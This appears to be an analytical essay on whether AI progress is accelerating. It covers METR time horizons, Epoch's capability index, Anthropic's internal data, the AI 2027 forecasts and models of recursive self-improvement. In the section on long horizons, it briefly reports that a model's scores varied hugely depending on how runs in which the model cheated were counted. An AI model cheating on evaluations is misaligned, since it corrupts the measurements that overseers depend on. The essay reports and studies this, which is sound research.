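If growth had been exponential throughout, the three rows would show the same doubling time, apart from noise. With the new tasks, the doubling time since 2024 is less than half the figure for the whole period, so a single straight line fits the data poorly.

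The size of the bend depends on the starting date. METR put the horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes, and that of GPT-4o, from May 2024, at 5 or 6 minutes, an increase of less than one doubling in 14 months. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached 320 minutes in November 2025, about six doublings in 18 months. A trend that begins in 2024 is steeper than one that begins in 2023 because it leaves out most of the lull before GPT-4o.

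The choice of tasks also affects the slope of the line. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones made the line steeper, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

Fithian (2026) found another distortion in the same 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR assumes that the difficulty of a task for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian estimated the shape of this relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

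This accounts for some of the rapid growth after GPT-4o, but not all of it. Between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes, the doubling time was under three months, and most of that rise was in the easy range. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the whole rise was above the easy range, but the doubling time was still only 3.7 months, about half the seven months METR originally reported.

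### Corrections and later readings

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, which is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the post-2024 rate. It therefore changed individual values more than the trend. In *The Task Horizon*, Poleg gives the doubling times from METR's later fits for 26 models as about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, close to the January figures.

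Several groups have since put the current doubling time at about four months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario of a rapid takeoff, lowered their estimates from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They cited METR's new tasks and newer models staying on the fast trend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, estimated 4.2 months for METR's 80 percent horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives "roughly every four months." These estimates all rely heavily on METR's measurements, so they are not independent.

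AISI's own cybersecurity tasks provide a more independent check. The institute first estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every 8 months, then revised this to 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded both trends. On a logarithmic plot, the line could be getting steadily steeper, or it could have steepened just once, with the first estimate made too early to reflect the change fully.

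### Horizons longer than the tasks

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The January set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. A strong model completes most of the long tasks, so its success curve falls to 50% at task lengths where the set has few tasks or none. The estimate is largely an extrapolation, and a handful of results can change it substantially.

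METR added the warning in May 2026, when it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the chart. In June it published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from about 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. The two values are 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

Errors in the estimated human times for long tasks can also bend the line. Suppose the estimates for tasks of eight hours or more were twice the true times. Only recent models do well enough on those tasks for the errors to affect their horizons. Their estimated horizons would be up to twice the true values, while those of older models would not change, so the line would turn upward at its recent end.

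METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The steady exponential therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers, and progress on judgment may follow a different curve.

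### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Like Elo ratings in chess, the scores have no natural zero, so only their differences are meaningful, not their ratios. The index therefore belongs on a linear axis, where a constant gain in points per year is a straight line.

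That line also steepened. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch dated the change to April 2024 and found that the best score had since risen by about 15 points a year, up from 8, an increase of about 90 percent. The pace has changed little since then. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the top score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reported a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, compared with 14 since late 2024 on Epoch's.

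In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that a gain of five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of METR's 80 percent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the doubling time would be 4.3 months, and at 8 points it would be 7.5 months. Both are close to METR's figures for the same periods. However, the rule comes from models that appear in both records, so the match shows mainly that the two measures move together.

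A high score on Epoch's index doesn't guarantee good work in an office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### A second bend at Anthropic

The best evidence that a line is still bending upward comes from Anthropic's capability index. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for more kinds of error, METR estimated overall that progress was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3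 times.

Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the plot as a line that suddenly becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. Three of the points, which strongly affect its shape, are internal models better than any public model. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, which would raise the level once and leave the slope unchanged. A steeper slope would instead bring extra gains every year. Zvi thinks the internal models rule out the single jump.

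Few outsiders can check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later slope look more impressive than it is.

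One company can also accelerate without the whole field accelerating. Naam says much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leading models. If progress in the best models from all companies had sped up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, the ECI should be rising by about 27 points a year, far above the 16 that Epoch's and OpenAI's figures give. Unreleased models could explain part of the gap, because the ECI excludes them until they come out.

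OpenAI has published another measure, perplexity, which follows a different curve. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi found that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. METR's horizon rose nearly a hundredfold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, while OpenAI's perplexity was almost flat. Most of the gains in that period evidently came from later training and from models that reason at length before they answer. Ord suspects that the shape of the perplexity chart is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

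### Why several curves fit the same points

An exponential has two adjustable numbers, a hyperbola or an S-curve has three, and two exponentials joined at a bend have four. METR's January table had only 11 models that set a record at release. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a span of more than two doublings.

That much noise hides slight curvature on a logarithmic plot. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the curve over a sixteenfold rise differs from a straight line between its ends by at most about 16 percent. An uncertainty of a factor of four for a single model would easily hide that difference. Even with more than a century of computing data, Nagy and colleagues could not distinguish a single change of slope from a hyperbola.

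Adding more models would help less than if their errors were independent, because every model is tested on the same tasks. If the human completion time recorded for a task is wrong, the points for many models shift together. The points can then look like a smooth trend even when part of it comes from an error in the task times.

The apparent pattern has already changed once with new measurements. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Those figures suggest a line that gets slightly steeper each year. METR's January figures, which include new tasks, make it easier to draw a single fast line from 2024 onwards.

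METR prefers exponentials. It reports that an exponential fit the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear trend or a hyperbola did. But most of the fast period came after March 2025, and the three doubling times in the January table are evidence against a single exponential. METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in the early data can change the estimated ceiling greatly.

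*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) splits AI ability into two parts, one for the basic models and one for reasoning, and fits a separate curve to each. Of the three types of curve the researchers tried, the S-curve had by far the smallest error, and it predicted a plateau in the near future. It also had a smaller error than METR's exponential, but the researchers say this comparison is not rigorous because their model has more adjustable parameters. They measured the error on the same points they had used to fit the curves, which favours flexible curves.

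The plateau had not appeared on checkable tasks by METR's November update. The paper's account of the past could still be right, since another breakthrough as large as reasoning would start a new S-curve on top of the old ones. A series of these curves can look exponential as long as breakthroughs keep coming.

The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* also predicts a slowdown, but a milder one. According to the post, METR's data show time horizons growing about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts at tasks with checkable results. Companies had spent little on it, so they could multiply the amount quickly. Once it makes up a large share of their computing budgets, it can grow only about as fast as those budgets. The post therefore predicts that growth will slow again in 2026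 or 2027, so the line would steepen around 2024 and later become less steep.

### The superexponential assumption in AI 2027

The *AI 2027* forecast of April 2025 gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, because infinitely many doublings fit into that period.

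An infinite horizon isn't absurd in itself, since it may only mean perfect reliability on one kind of task. If AI systems eventually become able to do tasks of any length, their horizon must at some point outgrow any exponential, which is a reason to expect the curve to steepen. But this doesn't determine when the steepening starts or how strong it is, and the forecast date depends on both.

In August 2025, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for the best earlier models. A reader replied that the superexponential line in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of the year, and could not see how any model would get there in time. None seems to have done so, but Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours in early 2026, only a few months late. The comparison is approximate because METR changed its tasks in between.

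The forecasters have since become less attached to the assumption. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists two large weaknesses in forecasts from time horizons. People disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, which can lead to vastly different predictions, and nobody knows which horizon, if any finite one, would let a company do without human programmers. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers' work, and they also use revenue.

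### Horizons on real research tasks

Naam thinks all of these charts mislead, because benchmark tasks are much tidier than the work inside AI companies. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he calculates from the companies' published data that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from the ECI are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, and the original *AI 2027* line is more than 100 times as long. He adds that OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either forecast implied.

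A constant 33-fold gap would be only five doublings, or 20 months of progress at four months per doubling. A growing gap would be more damaging, because the benchmark would then overstate the growth rate as well as the level.

The growth rate on real tasks seems to depend heavily on the success rate required. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 percent. Logistic curves through these figures, using each range's geometric midpoint, give a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80 percent horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to about 16.

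These calculations are rough, and the 80 percent figures rely on extrapolating far below the two ranges. They still suggest how Naam and the benchmark forecasters could both be partly right, since AI may be getting much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have given agents a different mix of tasks as the models improved, so the October tasks may have been harder than the March ones.

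### What each curve predicts for 2027 and 2028

The table shows how much the time horizon would grow from late 2026 under four interpretations of the record. The one-bend line keeps a doubling time of four months. The line that is still bending starts with a doubling time of four months and then follows the 10 percent rule from *AI 2027*. The S-curve had an early doubling time of four months and is now halfway to its ceiling.

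| Reading | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Doubling time after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight since 2019 | 1.9 times | 3.6 times | 13 times | 6.5 months |
| Bent once, in 2024 | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times | 4 months |
| Still bending | 2.9 times | 10 times | 415 times | 1.6 months |
| S-curve at its midpoint | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 2 times | None, near its ceiling |

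One more year of good measurements should separate the S-curve from the two fast lines. If growth returns to its older pace, as *METR Time Horizons* predicts, the horizon would again double about every seven months and rise about elevenfold in two years, almost the same as on the straight line. Telling one bend from continuous bending will take longer, because after a year the two differ by only about 30 percent, much less than the uncertainty for a single model. After two years they differ by a factor of more than six.

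The ECI may show sooner whether the line bent once or is still bending, because it doesn't depend on a few very long tasks. If the line bent once, the index should keep gaining 14 to 16 points a year. If the line is still bending and Naam's rule of thumb holds, the index would gain about 17 points in the first year and 27 in the second. If the frontier sped up as much as Anthropic's index has, the gain would be about 27 points in the first year.

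Some forecasters expect a much sharper bend than the one in the table. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. The term means roughly a system that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50 percent and notes that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move such dates dramatically.

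These forecasts could be proven wrong by the end of 2027. If companies' best internal models gain no more that year than in 2026, the acceleration is not compounding, even if the line stays as steep as it is now. Testing this will require companies to publish dated scores for internal models, since public releases can lag behind them by months.

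## How strong the feedback in AI research is now

Once AI systems do all the research, growth is hyperbolic if λ, which measures how much extra researchers add to progress, is larger than β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As Ord notes, *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) models AI that can already do research as well as a person. Current systems do only part of the research, so their feedback could be too weak to bend the line on a logarithmic plot even if λ is well above β. Researchers therefore have to estimate λ and β separately from the current strength of the feedback.

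### Estimates of λ and β from past research

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares several ways to estimate the exponents λ and β. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If both grow exponentially, the result equals λ/β, so a value above 1 means λ is larger than β. Between 1948 and 2014, total factor productivity in the United States grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent, which gives a ratio of 0.27. A statistical model that allows for random shocks gives about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06 if λ is assumed to be positive.

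The ratio is much easier to estimate than either exponent. Productivity and research effort rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data are about as useful for estimating λ and β individually as three independent observations would be. The data could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Erdil and colleagues suspect that the measure of research effort is flawed, because it divides investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of male graduates, and a graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015.

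The returns seem to be higher in software. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collects estimates by Epoch AI for five kinds of software. The most relevant is computer vision, where the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Its median estimate of λ/β is 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4.

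The table converts the central estimates into the feedback exponent r, assuming λ is 1, which means researchers never duplicate one another's work. Linear programming finds the best mix of quantities within fixed limits, and satisfiability solvers look for true-or-false values that meet a set of conditions.

| Field | λ/β | Feedback exponent r, if λ is 1 | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
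|---|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 0.25 | −2 | 8 times |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.19 times |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 | 0.94 times |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 1.29 | 0.82 times |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | 1.38 | 0.77 times |
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | 1.71 | 0.61 times |

Four of the five software fields are above the hyperbolic threshold of 1, but most of the five are poor guides to current AI. The chess programs and the two kinds of solver mostly don't use deep learning, and the reinforcement learning figure measures savings in data, not computing power. Computer vision is the closest match, but its range extends below the threshold. Eth and Davidson add that preliminary work at Epoch gave language models a value at least as high as that for computer vision.

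Eth and Davidson's own best guess for AI software is a ratio between about 1 and 4, with high uncertainty. This is higher than the estimate for computer vision, which is based on training efficiency and so leaves out improvements made after training and abilities that earlier systems lacked. They think that counting each of these could up to double the ratio. This assumes that research effort grew no faster when the people who made those improvements are included, which may not be true of a field as new as post-training. The top of the range also matches a cruder comparison, in which algorithms of all kinds improved by 28 percent a year while the number of American programmers grew by about 7 percent a year. Eth and Davidson advise taking that comparison "with an especially large grain of salt".

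Even a precise ratio would not show how fast growth would accelerate, because that also depends on λ. A ratio of 1.4 gives an r of 1.29 if λ is 1, but only 1.09 if λ is 0.3. With the lower λ, the equation takes more than three times as long to reach its singularity from the same initial growth rate. A ratio below 1 can still allow fast progress. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With a ratio of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but AI software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. With a ratio of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

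### Computing power for experiments

These estimates attribute progress to researchers, but researchers also had growing computing power for experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that staff and computing power have both recently grown about threefold a year. They also cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. If AI replaced the researchers but the supply of chips stayed fixed, many automated researchers might wait for the results of a few experiments.

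A limit on experiments could greatly weaken the feedback. Suppose that researchers contribute a third of total research effort and experiments two thirds, that both grew equally fast in the past, and that λ/β for their combined effort is 1.4. If the number of experiments can't increase, doubling the number of researchers raises total effort by only 26 percent. The ratio for researchers alone is then about 0.47, far below the threshold. The one-third share is a guess, but it matches Cottier and colleagues' (2024) estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models.

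Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, as they have in the past, so the same chips can run more experiments. If the number of useful experiments doubled each time efficiency doubled, the ratio in the example would return to 1.4. For the ratio to stay above 1, the number of experiments would have to rise by at least 49 percent with each doubling of efficiency.

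They might not if useful experiments have to grow along with the models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimate that algorithms for initial training became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at the scale of leading models. Some improvements evidently help only in large training runs, so small experiments would miss them. In an extreme version of this idea, better algorithms add nothing once they outpace the computing power available for training, and progress stops until more chips arrive. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models simply because they expected models to keep growing. If the supply of chips were fixed, they would have a reason to look for other kinds.

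There is little evidence on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive. Companies could test it by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

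Training time is another obstacle, because a new model can take months to train no matter how many researchers there are. Eth and Davidson think more efficient algorithms could progressively shorten training too.

### A threshold for current systems

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI's contribution would keep raising the growth rate even with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. In the simplest version of their model, this happens if the product of three quantities is above 1:

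1. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The researchers put both at a factor of three a year, so the result is 1.
2. The proportional increase in research effort when AI models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is almost unknown.
3. The number of index points that models gain from a given improvement in efficiency. Past scores suggest about 4.5 points for each doubling.

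The loop is therefore self-sustaining if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, that is, if each point adds roughly 15 percent. Under this model of the loop, Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, made its research roughly 15 percent more productive. This resembles Yudkowsky's thought experiment about giving Intel's engineers computers from the future, but an AI company could actually carry it out.

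The researchers' rough estimate of the real figure starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code, its tool for delegating programming tasks to AI. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold increase is about 9 percent per point. The researchers think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, which would make the true figure lower. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

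The result also depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year, which covers only initial training. Estimates that cover all of model development range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows the strength of the loop (the product of the three quantities) under different assumptions, all with research effort growing threefold a year.

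| Increase in research effort over 16 index points | Strength if efficiency triples each year | Strength if efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1. The index's recent growth fits the lower rate of efficiency growth better. The computing power used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, which should add 9 or 10 points a year to the index, and a yearly tripling of efficiency should add another 7. The total is close to the index's recent gain of 14 to 16 points a year, whereas tenfold efficiency growth would bring the total to about 24. This is a weak check, though, because by the same method, computing power alone should have added more than the 8 points a year the index gained before April 2024.

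An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. A fourfold gain is two doublings, and if the second came entirely within the last four points, each of those points would have added about 19 percent, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call their numbers "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

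Spending gives a second way to estimate the same quantity. Older research on the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer implies that one index point is worth about 15 to 30 percent more AI labour. The effect on total research effort depends on how much of the research budget is spent on running AI models. That share would have to be between half and all of the budget for one index point to add 15 percent to total research effort.

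No company publishes agents' share of its research spending, but a chart from OpenAI allows a rough estimate. The median researcher there spent almost nothing on coding agents in February 2026, about $150 a day in June and about $600 a day in late August, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026). If a researcher costs $1,200 a day, agents make up a third of the combined spending on people and agents. One index point would then add at most 10 percent to research effort. Including the cost of experiments would lower the agents' share, as would higher pay for researchers, but average spending on agents may be above the median because some researchers use them heavily. Another fourfold rise in spending on agents would bring their share to two thirds and the upper estimate to 20 percent, before counting the cost of experiments.

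### How much of the research AI does

*When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's staff worked much like those of any other technology company until 2023. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit entire files. Anthropic has since published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic made the ratings with its own models, so the index is not independent.

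It also measures who does the work, not how fast the work gets done. Suppose 26 percent of working time vanished and the rest took as long as before. Work that used to take 100 days would then take 74, so the speed-up would be at most 1.35 times. Doubling the speed would require half of the time to vanish, and quadrupling it would require three quarters.

The index doesn't measure working time, so 1.35 is not an estimate of Anthropic's speed-up. The tasks that Claude leads may have taken up less than 26 percent of people's time, and people still have to supervise them. Claude may also do work that nobody would otherwise have found time for, which adds to progress without shortening any existing task.

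Anthropic's system card of September 2026, a safety and capability report on its models, finds no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. This is compatible with METR's October estimate that the company's progress had become roughly twice as fast, because METR's range went down to 1.3 times and AI may not have caused the whole increase.

Other measures of AI's contribution are higher but harder to convert into research speed. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code does not mean proportionally more discoveries. The company also compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at decision points in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025. The comparison is better evidence about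 research ability than the code count, because choosing what to try next is the part of the job sceptics most often expect to remain human.

Agents working alone have done less well on a problem that people had already worked on intensively. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that people needed roughly 16 hours for each one percent of speed-up, or about $2,500 at METR's assumed wage, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, enough to pay people for a speed-up of about 4 percent. AI agents have so far made only small contributions to the contest.

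*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think that AI is picking only the low-hanging fruit. If so, agents could make rapid progress at first on each new problem, then run out of easy improvements until a better model arrives.

Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and describe how they might end. Suppose two processes each account for half of the computation used to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to it can make training more than twice as efficient. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

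Even a self-sustaining feedback loop might affect only some abilities. AI research depends heavily on tasks with checkable results, such as making code run faster. Progress on these tasks could accelerate while the abilities that matter to most of the economy improved at their old pace. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration.

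### Other causes of a faster trend

AI feedback is only one possible cause of an upward bend on a logarithmic plot. Genewein and colleagues divide the growth of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, into three factors. Each year, computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, investment in chips about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Together, these make effective computing power grow about 11-fold a year. If investment began growing fourfold a year instead, effective computing power would grow 18-fold a year, and the line would get steeper even if AI had contributed nothing to research.

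New training methods can have the same effect. Human researchers could have produced all of the acceleration that the post *METR Time Horizons* attributes to reinforcement learning.

The timing also counts against feedback as the cause of the 2024 bend. Epoch dates the bend to April 2024, ten months before Claude Code came out, and in early 2025 researchers still could not show that AI made engineers faster. Feedback is a more plausible explanation for the second bend, which METR found in Anthropic's internal data from October 2025 onwards. Coding agents were spreading through the company by then, but its spending and training methods were also changing.

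Feedback can make progress faster without making it self-sustaining. At the strength of 0.56 from the table, each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain 0.56 times as large, which leads to another, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original gain (1 + 0.56 + 0.31 + …). If the number of researchers and the supply of chips keep growing at steady rates, the growth rate of efficiency settles at no less than about 2.3 times what it would be without AI. On a logarithmic plot, the line bends upward and then becomes straight again. At a strength of 0.28, which corresponds to a twofold gain in research effort, the growth rate would settle at about 1.4 times the rate without AI.

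Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that AI building AI has already sped up progress. Naam says that the level has risen but the rate has not kept climbing. These claims can both be true if the feedback loop is below the threshold. If the loop kept getting stronger, the growth rate would climb further, because the effect grows quickly near the threshold. A strength of 0.8 would eventually multiply the growth rate by five, and 0.9 by ten.

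Even full automation of AI research might not accelerate progress if each improvement were harder to make than the last. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective computing power would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of past predictions, gave an 8 percent chance.

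Higher spending can itself result from feedback, because better AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on more chips. The model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues includes this economic loop, and Cunningham and colleagues show that it can push total feedback strength above 1 when the research loop alone is below 1. AI companies' revenue roughly triples each year while the Epoch index gains about 15 points, so each point corresponds to roughly 7 percent more revenue. If training budgets grew in proportion to revenue, this loop would have a strength of nearly 0.5. Adding the research loop's 0.56 would bring the total to just over 1.

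That sum is too generous because it treats all of the growth in revenue as the result of better models. Most of the companies' spending also still comes from outside investors. The loop looks far weaker across the whole economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues (2026), nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop, so these loops could steepen the line over several years but would not explain a sudden bend.
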